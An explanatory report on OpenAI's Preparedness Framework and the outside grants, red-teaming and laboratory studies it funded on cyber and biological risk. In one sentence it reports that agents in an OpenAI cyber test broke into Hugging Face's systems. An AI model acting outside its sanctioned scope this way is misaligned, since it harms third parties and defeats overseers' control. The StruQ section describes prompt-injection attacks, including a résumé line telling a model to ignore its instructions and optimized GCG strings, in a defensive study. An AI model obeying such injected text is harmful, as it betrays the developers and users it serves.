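# OpenAI's outside partnerships and grants on biological and cyber risk

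## The risk categories and the kinds of outside work attached to them

OpenAI tests its AI models for a short list of dangerous abilities before it releases them, including the ability to help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Since 2023 it has also paid for, hosted or joined work on these two dangers by outsiders, including academic researchers, a US national laboratory, government AI institutes and security practitioners. Some of this work measures how dangerous the models are, and some tries to break the protections around them. The rest gives people who defend against outbreaks and intrusions access to the models.

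The risk categories and most of the subject's vocabulary come from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's written policy for measuring dangerous capabilities in its models and deciding what safeguards they need.

### Two versions and an unfinished third

In a statement for the UK AI Safety Summit of 2023, OpenAI described a planned framework and a new team, called Preparedness, that would do the research behind it. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), came out on 18 December and covered four categories of risk: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which meant a model's capacity to gather resources, copy itself or do AI research without people. Each category had four levels, from low to critical. OpenAI would grade each model with and without its safeguards, and committed to releasing only models graded medium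 or lower with safeguards on. It would stop adding capabilities to a model that was still critical with safeguards on. OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and said the empirical study of such risks had barely begun.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025), drops the low and medium levels, which OpenAI says played no part in how the process ran, and ends the double grading. OpenAI now measures what a model can do when it rarely refuses, then judges separately whether the safeguards are good enough.

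The revision also sets explicit criteria for tracked categories, the types of severe risk for which the framework defines capability thresholds. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To qualify, a risk needs a plausible causal path from the model to harm on that scale, and OpenAI must be able to measure the capability behind it. The harm must be one that people could not already cause with the tools available around 2021. It must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

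OpenAI sets High and Critical thresholds for three risks: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of the old autonomy category, to a lower tier of "research categories", which it studies without setting such thresholds. Its reason for moving nuclear and radiological threats was that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

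OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. It argued that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that many of its problems need society-level solutions, and it now relies on product rules and misuse investigations instead. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this wholly unconvincing and pointed to the critical level set in 2023, which described a model able to persuade almost anyone to act against their natural interest. The objection has force, because such a model would surely meet any sensible definition of severe harm. But measurability is also one of the criteria, and it is unclear whether anyone could measure how close a model is to that level.

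A risk category close to persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which lists harmful manipulation alongside cyber offense, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. OpenAI (2026) presented the document as an account of how its practices fit new Californian and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

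OpenAI is preparing a third version of its Preparedness Framework. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. Weeks earlier, agents in one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI pledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was in progress. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical under the 2025 thresholds. At the end of that month, OpenAI was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to a post quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans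 to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A short search in early December 2026 found no published third version, although OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

### What High and Critical mean

High capability is the threshold at which a model could significantly ease an existing route to severe harm. Critical capability is the threshold above it, at which a model could open a new route. In plain words, the 2025 definitions for the two categories that matter here come to this:

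| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice with basic technical training enough help to create a known biological or chemical threat. | The model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to a new agent in the US government's most dangerous class. Or, connected to laboratory equipment, it makes a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish with no person involved. |
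| Cybersecurity | The model removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks: it runs whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or it automates finding and exploiting the flaws that matter in practice. | Equipped with tools and working alone, the model finds unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and builds working attacks on them. Or it devises and carries out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. |

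A High model needs adequate safeguards before release and strong security during development. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to sell it. OpenAI committed to halt development of such a model until it had specified what safeguards would be enough.

Some of these thresholds have changed since 2023. A model used to count as high risk if it could help an expert develop any new threat, and as critical if it could help anyone make a known one. The 2025 text has neither clause. By contrast, the critical threshold for cybersecurity is now lower. The first version required a model that could write working exploits across all software projects, while the current one requires them only for "many" hardened critical systems, which a real model can achieve.

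The biology threshold measures a model's help against what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Researchers call this kind of difference uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. An experiment that gives its control group today's internet, with AI-written answers mixed into the search results, uses a stronger baseline than the framework does, so it may find a smaller effect than the one the threshold refers to.

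OpenAI can apply a threshold's safeguards without firm evidence that a model has reached that threshold. It took this approach, called precautionary treatment, in biology with ChatGPT agent in 2025.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an assessment posted to an online forum, credits the framework's second version with a clearer structure but finds that it "isn't much of a commitment", because it sets no level of assurance that safeguards must reach. Its author worried most about the cyber thresholds. Cybersecurity is the only category in which reaching High triggers protections against a model that misbehaves on its own, so setting the cyber threshold too high would delay those protections as well as those against hacking.

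### Who decides

Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests, and the results go in a report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from across the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper research. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews a second report, on the safeguards, and recommends whether to release the model. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision, appoints the group's members and chair, and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) still gives the advisory group its reviewing role and the committee its oversight role.

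No outside tester, grantee or partner has a vote. The advisory group may ask independent experts for an opinion but doesn't have to. OpenAI has also loosened its promise of outside checking. In 2023 it wrote that qualified third parties would audit its evaluations at intervals set by the advisory group. In 2025 it wrote that it would work with third parties "when available and feasible" if it judged that a release needed deeper testing.

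There is some doubt about who does the groundwork. Under the first version, the Preparedness team was to do the research, run the evaluations and help arrange outside audits. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists.

### Why a threshold calls for outsiders

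When a model is getting close to High in biology, OpenAI needs a threat model, an account of how a novice would use the model to make a biological weapon. Software engineers mostly lack the knowledge to write one. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (OpenAI, 2025), published when the company expected its next models to reach High, describes consulting specialists in biosecurity, bioweapons and bioterrorism to shape its threat model and tests. OpenAI took a similar step in cybersecurity that December. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk and would set up a Frontier Risk Council of experienced cyber defenders to advise it.

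OpenAI can run question sets itself, covering the stages of making a biological weapon from the first idea to release. These show what a model knows, but not whether a beginner would get further in practice with the model's help. Testing that requires a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological or chemical materials. Instead of having beginners grow a pathogen, experimenters give them a proxy task, a harmless one that needs some of the same skills. The framework lists wet-lab studies and assessments by independent evaluators among its "deep dives", which check the findings of the automated tests. By June 2025 OpenAI was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on AI in wet labs, and with CAISI and the UK's AISI, the American and British government bodies that test AI models. OpenAI conceded that its assessments rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how people would go about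 making such weapons.

Safeguards need red teaming, which means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave. This is hard to staff in biology. OpenAI points out that most expert red teamers cannot tell whether an answer about a virus is dangerous, and most biologists have no practice in tricking a model into giving a dangerous answer. OpenAI hired or invited both kinds of experts, and paired them for the most sophisticated attacks.

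The framework accepts three kinds of argument that misuse is under control: the model refuses, monitoring catches the misuse in time, or the people with access will not do harm. The third is the basis of trusted access, which gives vetted users a more capable or less restricted model than the public gets. Trusted access addresses a problem created by the other safeguards, since a model trained to withhold laboratory detail from the public also withholds it from vaccine researchers. The framework's 2023 text, which predates the trusted access programs, already mentioned restricting a model to trusted parties as a way to reduce its risk.

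OpenAI cannot put safeguards on other companies' models. If dangerous capabilities spread anyway, the remaining protections are patched software, DNA suppliers that screen their orders, and early detection of outbreaks. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must contribute to better defensive cybersecurity tools and policies at the High threshold, but the corresponding requirement for pandemic preparedness applies only at Critical.

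### Five forms of outside work

These needs have produced five kinds of arrangement, which differ most in who keeps the evidence. Contracts vary, so the descriptions below cover the usual case.

- A research grant gives an outside researcher money or API credits, which are prepaid use of a company's models, valued at the company's own prices and not redeemable for cash. The researcher runs the project and owns the data and any paper. OpenAI holds the record of who applied, who won and how much they got.
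- In a joint study, OpenAI and a partner such as a national laboratory design the work together. Both hold results, and either may have reasons to keep some of them back, which in biology can be good ones.
- Paid or invited testing produces evidence for OpenAI's own decision. The testers know what they found, but the public mostly learns of it from the system card, the report a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI writes the card, and the framework allows it to shorten or redact such disclosures to protect safety or intellectual property.
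- A meeting leaves very little behind. The host has the guest list and the notes, and outsiders can check an announcement and whatever the participants later do.
- Under sponsored access, OpenAI provides the model, often at its own expense, and the users do their own work with it. They own what they make. OpenAI holds the usage figures and decides who gets in and who stays. In OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), its plan for this kind of work in biology, the company promises to publish high-level findings where that creates no hazard, and it keeps the power to narrow or revoke access.

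Grantees can publish results that embarrass OpenAI without asking anyone's permission, but OpenAI itself reports how many defenders used a model, and it wants the program to look useful.

### Did the categories choose the work?

OpenAI's 2026 biodefense plan describes the company's work on safeguards and evaluations as "guided by" the Preparedness Framework. By OpenAI's account, it first decides which dangers are severe and sets thresholds, then seeks outside help as its models approach them.

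Parts of the record fit that explanation less well. The first framework already sketched a trial in which biology students would plan with either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT, so the experiment was under consideration when the categories were new. A risk must be measurable to be tracked, which favors fields that already have tests. OpenAI also announced a biodefense summit while it was expecting models to reach High, although the framework calls for help with pandemic preparedness only at Critical.

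OpenAI's risk categories may have determined which outside work it supported, or they may have been labels for work already under way. The difference matters for displacement, meaning the research that people would have done or funded if the resources had not gone to biological and cyber work. If the categories determine where the money goes, persuasion research may have lost support when persuasion was removed from the list in April 2025. If they only label what OpenAI and its partners were doing anyway, the removal changed little outside the document.

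## Grant records and funded papers from the cybersecurity program, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI launched its Cybersecurity Grant Program in June 2023, half a year before it published the first version of the Preparedness Framework. So the framework's cybersecurity category can't be why OpenAI started the program, though the same concern may have motivated both. The public evidence on the program is a few OpenAI web pages, which give terms and totals, and the papers and code that grantees released.

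### The terms of 2023

OpenAI announced a $1 million fund that it would distribute in increments of $10,000 as cash, API credits or equivalent support. The fund aimed to get advanced AI to defenders "first and most", find ways to measure how good AI models are at cybersecurity, and raise the level of discussion about the subject. OpenAI suggested sixteen project ideas, including automatic sorting of security alerts, automatic patching, decoy systems that trap intruders, and help moving old code to programming languages that prevent common memory errors. It strongly preferred practical tools and methods, gave priority to applicants with a clear plan for sharing their results with the public, and would not consider offensive projects.

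That last rule is hard to reconcile with the aim of measuring capabilities, because the obvious way to test a model's ability to attack systems is to have it attack one. OpenAI seems to have interpreted the rule loosely, since one of its grants went to an MIT group that automates red teaming.

Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program terms* (2023), grantees keep their intellectual property and may spend the grant only on the approved project. They must tell OpenAI about any other funding for the work, and OpenAI may use their names and project descriptions in its publicity. The terms do not require grantees to publish, report back, or credit OpenAI in a paper. Linking grants to results therefore depends on what researchers choose to put in their acknowledgements.

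### What the counts imply

By June 2024, OpenAI had received over 600 applications, according to its *Empowering defenders through our Cybersecurity Grant Program* (2024). By March 2025, it had reviewed more than a thousand applications and funded 28 research projects, according to its *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025).

The acceptance rate was below 3%. This partly reflects the fund's size rather than the quality of the applications. A $1 million fund with a minimum grant of $10,000 can support at most 100 projects, so with a thousand applicants, the program had to reject at least nine in ten, however good they were.

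If OpenAI spent $1 million on the 28 projects, the average grant was about $36,000. OpenAI has not said whether it spent that amount, and it may have spent less or added to the fund. It also has not published the split between cash and credits, which pay only for running OpenAI's models. A grant of $36,000 in cash could pay for part of a graduate student's year.

All of these figures come from OpenAI, and the trade press added none of its own. Naraine's *OpenAI Unveils Million-Dollar Cybersecurity Grant Program* based its report of the launch on the company's statement.

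### The eight named projects

OpenAI described eight grantees in a June 2024 post and named none in its March 2025 update, so at least 20 of the 28 projects appear in neither.

| Grantee | Project | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| David Wagner's lab, University of California, Berkeley | Defenses against prompt injection, in which text supplied by an attacker takes over a model | AI systems |
| Adam Breuer's lab, Dartmouth College | Stopping attackers from reconstructing a model's private training data | AI systems |
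| Mithril Security, a company | Running models so that the provider's own administrators can't see users' data | AI systems |
| Boston University | Improving models' ability to find and fix flaws in code | Other software |
| University of California, Santa Cruz | AI agents that respond to network intruders on their own | Computer networks |
| MIT | Automated red teaming and hacking contests | Computer networks, by testing them |
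| Coguard, a company | Finding mistakes in how people configure software | Other software |
| Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, an individual | Workshops and free tools on AI for students, journalists and investigators | Nothing directly; it trains people |

Three of the eight protect AI systems. Only one of the sixteen ideas from 2023 clearly did, which was to keep data secret while a graphics chip processes it. Mithril built something close to this. The distinction matters for judging whether OpenAI's risk categories steered its outside work. The cybersecurity category in the Preparedness Framework covers a model's ability to attack others. A defense against prompt injection makes an AI product safer to use, but it doesn't measure that ability or do much to protect the hospitals and power companies that a capable model might help someone attack.

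### Protecting AI systems

Applications built on language models usually join the developer's instructions and the user's data into one block of text. If such an application scores résumés, an applicant can hide a line in theirs telling the model to ignore its instructions and award the top score, and the model may comply. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Wagner's group, compares this to a trick from the early days of payphones. Callers could get free calls by whistling a certain tone into the handset, because the network sent its control signals down the same line as the voices. Telephone companies fixed this by separating the two channels, and StruQ tries to separate instructions from data in the same way.

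The system has two parts, a front end and a change to the model's training. The front end takes the instruction and the data separately, deletes anything in the data that could pass for a special separator, and then joins the two with real separators. For training, the researchers left half of the examples unchanged. They added a second instruction to the data in a quarter of them, and in the remaining quarter they added a fake answer followed by a new instruction, as though the model had finished its first task. Examples with no data portion stayed unchanged. In every case, the researchers trained the model to respond only to the original instruction.

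The researchers tested the method on two small open models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, using 208 tasks and an injected command to print a particular word. The fake-answer attack worked 96% of the time on both undefended models and never on the defended ones. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the defended models, and the quality of their ordinary answers barely changed. With a warning added to the prompt instead, the fake-answer attack still worked 83% of the time.

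Attacks that a computer optimizes against the model did much better. One of them, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, searches for a string of characters that makes the model obey. It succeeded 58% of the time against the defended Llama model, down from 97% without the defense. Although the attack needs about 256,000 queries for each example, a defense that fails this often against a determined attacker is too unreliable for important uses. Chen and colleagues said the system was not yet fully secure. The defense also doesn't suit ordinary chatbots, because users would have to mark which parts of their messages were instructions.

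Several months after the first version of the paper, researchers at OpenAI introduced the "instruction hierarchy", which trains a model to prioritize the developer's messages over the user's, and the user's over text returned by tools. OpenAI used it in GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues describe the instruction hierarchy as a generalization of their own idea. No other traced paper comes as close to an OpenAI product, but the timing doesn't establish that the paper influenced OpenAI's work. OpenAI's chat format already used special markers to separate messages from different sources, and the problem was well known. The paper's acknowledgments list OpenAI among nine funders but don't name the grant.

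The Dartmouth project deals with a different leak. An image classifier retains traces of the pictures it learned from, and an attacker who can see its outputs can train a second network to run the process backwards and recover recognizable faces. Dibbo, Breuer and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness to Model Inversion Attacks via Sparse Coding Architectures*, try to make the classifier keep less. They alternate its ordinary layers with layers that re-describe their input using as few features as possible. Each of these layers solves the problem

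$$\min_{R}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X - R \circledast \Omega \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert R \rVert_1$$

where X is the input, Ω is a dictionary of features, and R is the record of which features the layer uses and how strongly. The symbol ⊛ stands for the operation that rebuilds the input from those features. The first term penalizes a poor reconstruction of the input, and the second penalizes the use of many features. The constant λ sets the balance between them. A larger λ discards more detail, including private detail that the classifier doesn't need.

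The team compared this design with nine alternatives on five sets of images, under three kinds of attack. Some of the simulated attackers had access to the network's internal outputs and to real training examples. The design's classification accuracy was about as good as that of the other defenses or better, and the attackers' reconstructions were worse by factors of 1.1 to 18.3, according to the abstract. The introduction gives a range of 1.1 to 720 for one of the same quality measures, so the size of the advantage depends heavily on how one measures it, and at the low end it is small. The experiments used image classifiers, including some for medical images, and the paper does not establish how well the method would work on large language models. Dibbo and colleagues released their code so that others can test defenses in the same way. The paper's subject matches OpenAI's description of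 the project at Breuer's lab.

Mithril produced code and a white paper. OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept that runs AI models inside a sealed environment that relies on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. A customer could then send data to an AI provider without trusting the provider's staff. OpenAI is such a provider, so the project would be useful to its business as well as to defenders.

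### Using AI to protect other systems

The Santa Cruz paper, *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), has the clearest link to the program. It acknowledges credits and funding from OpenAI's "Cybergrant program", as well as money from the US Air Force and a transportation security center.

The paper examines whether language models could replace or assist defenders trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns by trial and error from a score. The experiments used CAGE 4, a simulated network from an annual competition. Five defending agents each guard part of the network while an attacker tries to spread through it and simulated employees try to work. The defenders lose points whenever an employee can't use a service, whether the attacker broke it or a defender shut it down, so scores closer to zero are better.

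The simulator represents the network in numbers, so the researchers wrote software that turns each agent's view into plain text and the model's reply into an action. They also designed a one-byte message for the agents to send each other at every step. Five bits indicate which agents' zones have been the source of suspicious activity, two give the level of compromise in the sender's own zone, and one shows whether the sender is busy.

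A team made up entirely of language models (OpenAI's GPT-4o mini) scored an average of −2,547 against a range of attackers, compared with −493 for the team trained by reinforcement learning. The language models were also about 104 times slower, taking 78 minutes per run instead of 45 seconds. Against an attacker that targeted critical services, they did worse than having no defenders at all.

There are reasons to discount part of this gap. The trained agents were trained in the same simulator, while the researchers deliberately didn't tell the language models that there was a score. The score also counts only lost service, so a network can score well even when the attacker has quietly gained control of it. Castro and colleagues used small models to save time, and ran only two episodes for each setup. Even so, a fivefold difference is large, and some errors, such as misreading which agent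 had sent a warning, had nothing to do with scoring. The paper concludes that the agents can protect a network "with a security reasoning similar to a team of security operators", but it bases this on the models' explanations of their actions, which were much better than their results.

Other researchers have kept working on the question. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (2026) cites the Santa Cruz paper and was funded by the US Military Academy and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The citation doesn't confirm the earlier result.

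The Boston researchers whom OpenAI named released *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)* (Ullah, Han and colleagues, 2023) in December 2023, six months before OpenAI described their grant. They tested eight language models on 228 pieces of code, some with security flaws and some with the flaws repaired. The models often raised false alarms about repaired code. They were also easy to mislead with changes that had no effect on security, such as renaming a function or adding a familiar library call. Such changes led GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to answer wrongly in 17% of cases, and Google's PaLM2 in 26%. The acknowledgements list Red Hat and the US National Science Foundation but not OpenAI, so OpenAI may have awarded the grant because of this work rather than funded it.

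That verdict no longer holds for newer models. By March 2025, OpenAI had reported that its models, trained partly with the help of outside security experts, had found vulnerabilities in open-source software. Astra's Critical rating in 2026 is further evidence. The test set is still useful for checking whether a model understands a flaw or only recognizes suspicious words.

MIT's project comes closest to the framework's cybersecurity category. OpenAI says the group was working on a loop in which a model plans an attack step, carries it out and reports what happened. The group was also testing models in capture-the-flag contests, where players look for planted vulnerabilities in a controlled environment, according to OpenAI. *LLMs Killed the Script Kiddie* (2023), an MIT paper, describes a model that recommends an attacker's next move from the attacker's position in the network, earlier actions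 and observations. It also discusses whether such a system could make novice attackers more competent, which is the uplift question applied to hacking. The paper's subject and date fit the grant, but that isn't enough to show that the grant funded it.

Alongside the grants, OpenAI gave free ChatGPT Plus accounts to many people in cybersecurity. In June 2024 it said it would extend the offer to its team and enterprise products, starting with Uganda's research and education network.

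### The priorities of March 2025

When OpenAI reported its 28 funded projects, it also asked for proposals in five areas:

- using AI to find and patch software vulnerabilities;
- keeping models from exposing private training data;
- detecting and responding to skilled, persistent intruders;
- making AI work more accurately and reliably with existing security tools;
- making AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, harder to attack.

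Most of these continue projects that OpenAI was already funding. The Boston group worked on flaws in code, the Dartmouth group on training data, and the Santa Cruz group on responding to intruders. Wagner's work on prompt injection is directly relevant to the safety of agents, which read web pages and emails that an attacker may have written. OpenAI had just released two agents, Operator and deep research, and mentioned defenses against prompt injection in the same post. The list seems to have grown out of earlier grants and OpenAI's new products. The post doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework, whose second version came out three weeks later. None of the five areas covers measuring how well a model can carry out attacks, although measuring capabilities was one of the program's original aims.

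OpenAI also introduced microgrants of API credits for trying out an idea quickly. A later form, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program application*, lets people apply for a full research grant or for credits alone. OpenAI tells applicants that small, well-executed projects tend to have more impact than large ones, and asks for data on where current models fall short in security. It also mentions "thousands of applications in previous rounds", well above the count it gave in March 2025. Applicants must accept that OpenAI may develop or fund a similar or identical idea. This is a common precaution for a company that does its own research, but it could discourage people from submitting their best unpublished ideas.

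Credits later became central to the program. In 2026 OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits, according to *Socket Selected for OpenAI's Cybersecurity Grant Program* (Gooding, 2026), a post by one of the recipients.

### Rejected proposals, grant sizes and other funders

It is hard to say what the program favored because OpenAI has not published the proposals it turned down, or even a breakdown by subject. Three of the eight named projects protect AI systems, but OpenAI chose which eight to describe, and nobody outside the company knows the proportion among the other 20 or among the thousand applications. The scarcity of projects that measure attack capabilities may reflect what applicants proposed or what OpenAI wanted to fund.

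OpenAI has not said how much each grantee received, so the support behind a paper that thanks the company could be a few thousand dollars' worth of credits or a researcher's salary. Credits would suit a project like that of Castro and colleagues, who needed a model to choose an action for every agent at every step, with up to 2,500 calls for one run of an all-model team. They could have paid for only a small part of the work by Chen and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to grade answers but trained open models from Meta and Mistral, because their method needs a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

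It is also unclear how much of this research would have happened without OpenAI. StruQ had eight other funders, the Santa Cruz team had two, and the Boston paper credits none of its funding to OpenAI. Similar work went ahead elsewhere. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) used money from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which also helped pay for StruQ, to build *Cybench*, a test of models' hacking abilities based on public capture-the-flag challenges. Most of the academic papers would probably have appeared in some form anyway, perhaps later or with fewer experiments on OpenAI's models. The case that the grants made a difference is probably stronger for Bernadett-Shapiro's free workshops, since an individual without a laboratory has fewer places to apply, but OpenAI hasn't said what else supported them.

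## Laboratory experiments on whether AI helps novices, from Los Alamos onward

OpenAI let applicants propose the research in its cybersecurity program, but in biology it started with its own question, whether a chatbot makes it easier to create a biological weapon, and recruited outsiders to help answer it. The first study was a written test. The later studies of beginners took place in laboratories and took much longer, and OpenAI had a smaller role in them.

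### The written test of January 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a study of 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Biosecurity specialists at Gryphon Scientific wrote five research tasks, one for each stage of making a biological weapon. Each task dealt with a different agent and process, so that nobody would learn how to make any one weapon. Participants had up to five hours to write their answers, and graders scored them without knowing who had used GPT-4.

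On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Answers written with GPT-4 were also more complete, by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students, though this may only be because language models write at length. GPT-4 saved no time. OpenAI summed up the results as "at most a mild uplift".

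These figures don't show that experts gain more from AI than students do. The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get around its refusals. The students were also more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected.

None of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, which is needed because a study that tests many differences will probably find a few large ones by chance. OpenAI noted in a footnote that if it had tested only total accuracy, that difference would have been significant, because no correction would have been needed. It also questioned whether significance was the right standard. Statistical tests mostly guard against false alarms, but when the purpose is to warn of a dangerous model, missing a real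 danger can do far more harm than a false alarm. But nobody had worked out how large a gain would be dangerous. Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought that even "mild uplift" might overstate the results.

OpenAI published the study six weeks after the first version of the Preparedness Framework and presented it as part of its work under the framework. Six weeks is very little time to write the tasks, run criminal background checks on 100 people, test them and grade the answers. The study was probably well under way when the framework came out, so the published risk category is unlikely to have prompted it.

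The study's main gap was that participants did no hands-on biology. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. Its researchers had also found that step-by-step methods for dangerous work were easier to find online than they expected, even without AI. Because bioterrorism is still rare, they concluded that the bottleneck was more likely access to a laboratory or the skill to use one. If they were right, the written test measured help with a part of the problem that was already fairly easy.

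### What Los Alamos announced and what it did

In July 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced a study with Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government laboratory best known for nuclear weapons, to test AI in a working biology lab. The study would use GPT-4o with vision and a voice system that OpenAI had not yet released, so a beginner could point a camera at the equipment and ask what to do next. OpenAI said both experts and novices would take part, and their proxy tasks might include putting foreign DNA into an organism, growing cells and separating cells.

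Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) described the plan differently from OpenAI. Its announcement gave the danger from non-experts as a reason for the study but mentioned only experts as test subjects. Axios' *OpenAI partners with Los Alamos to study AI in the lab* reported that the initial experiment would help an unskilled person get bacteria to produce insulin. The laboratory published that experiment seventeen months later in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The experiment was much smaller than the one OpenAI had described.

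| | Announced in July 2024 | Reported in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o with voice and vision | o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, used through text |
| Participants | Experts and novices | Ten novices |
| Task | Possibly several standard procedures | One: getting bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin |
| Aim | Measure how much the model helps each group | Find out whether such a measurement is feasible |

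According to the paper, the researchers changed models after problems in early trial runs. They had given volunteers a version of ChatGPT that could see, hear and speak, but volunteers found it distracting and mostly fell back on text. Its instructions for laboratory equipment were also unreliable, and it often told people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one. This problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 and its "deep research" mode, which searches the web at length before answering. The invented button is therefore evidence about the earlier model, not the one used for the reported results. Users of o1 complained instead that its answers were so detailed that reading them slowed the work down.

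The paper doesn't explain what happened to the experts. Without them, the study covers only beginners and provides almost no evidence about one route to Critical capability in biology, in which a model helps an expert develop a new threat.

OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice, and Los Alamos paid for the research from its internal fund. In July 2025, five months before the paper appeared, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025) claimed that the findings showed ways AI can improve novices' skills, for good or bad purposes. The paper makes the weaker claim that the results are "consistent with" uplift.

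### Ten employees, three days

The ten participants were Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a wet lab. The researchers randomly assigned five to use o1 and the internet, and the other five to use the internet without AI. Each person had to insert a supplied piece of DNA into *E. coli* on the first day, grow the bacteria and switch on production of the insulin precursor on the second, and prepare a sample for testing on the third. Those who failed could try a second time.

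| | o1 and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Passed day 1, first attempt | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Passed day 2, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Passed day 3, first attempt | 3 of 3 | 1 of 1 |
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and the test found the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The paper's account of the second attempt is inconsistent. According to the text, one more person in the internet group succeeded, which would bring that group to two out of five, but the text then gives the total as three out of five. The record for each participant supports three. One person repeated all three days and passed each, and another, who had failed on day 2, resumed there and passed days 2 and 3. The text seems to omit one of them, perhaps the person who didn't start over or the person whose sample turned out not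 to contain the insulin precursor.

That laboratory test affects the results more than the miscount does. Romero-Severson and colleagues defined success as finding traces of the precursor in the sample, and one person in each group finished the steps but failed this test. By that definition, three people eventually succeeded with o1 and two without it. On first attempts alone, two succeeded with o1 and one without it. The more striking result of three against one comes from counting people who finished the steps, whether or not they made the product.

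### What ten people can show

Fisher's exact test is a standard way to check results from so few people. Suppose o1 made no difference, so the same four people would have finished on the first attempt whichever group they were in. Four finishers can be distributed among ten people in 210 ways, and in 110 of those the split between the groups is at least as uneven as three to one. The probability of such a split by chance, known as the p-value, is therefore 110/210, or about 0.52. Researchers usually call a result significant only if its p-value is below 0.05. After two attempts, the p-value is 1, because seven finishers can't be divided between two groups more evenly than four and three.

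With five people in each group, the number of finishers would have to differ by at least four for the result to be statistically significant. Even if o1 tripled the success rate from 20% to 60%, a study of this size would detect the effect only about one time in seven.

Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real effect the study's power, and they usually aim for 80%. A common formula for the number of people needed in each group is

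$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average. The constant 1.96 corresponds to the 5% standard for significance, and 0.84 to 80% power. For rates of 60% and 20%, the formula gives about 23 people per group, and Fisher's test would need a few more. For rates of 80% and 60%, the ones the study found after two attempts, it gives about 82.

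Biologists helped participants who got stuck, a problem that a larger sample would not have solved. They might, for example, help someone write another prompt without explicitly pointing to the next step. When a participant could go no further, an expert gave brief advice for the second attempt. The results after two attempts therefore measure how well beginners do with some tutoring, which the lone attacker the researchers had in mind would not have. It isn't obvious which group the help favored. More people in the internet group failed the first time and received this advice, which probably narrowed the gap, but only people with a model could benefit from help with prompts.

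The researchers also judged the task too easy. If most people can do something without AI, AI can't improve their chances much. Romero-Severson and colleagues add that their help may have made the task look easier than it was. They suggest making such tasks harder by limiting the time, leaving out some supplies or mislabeling samples.

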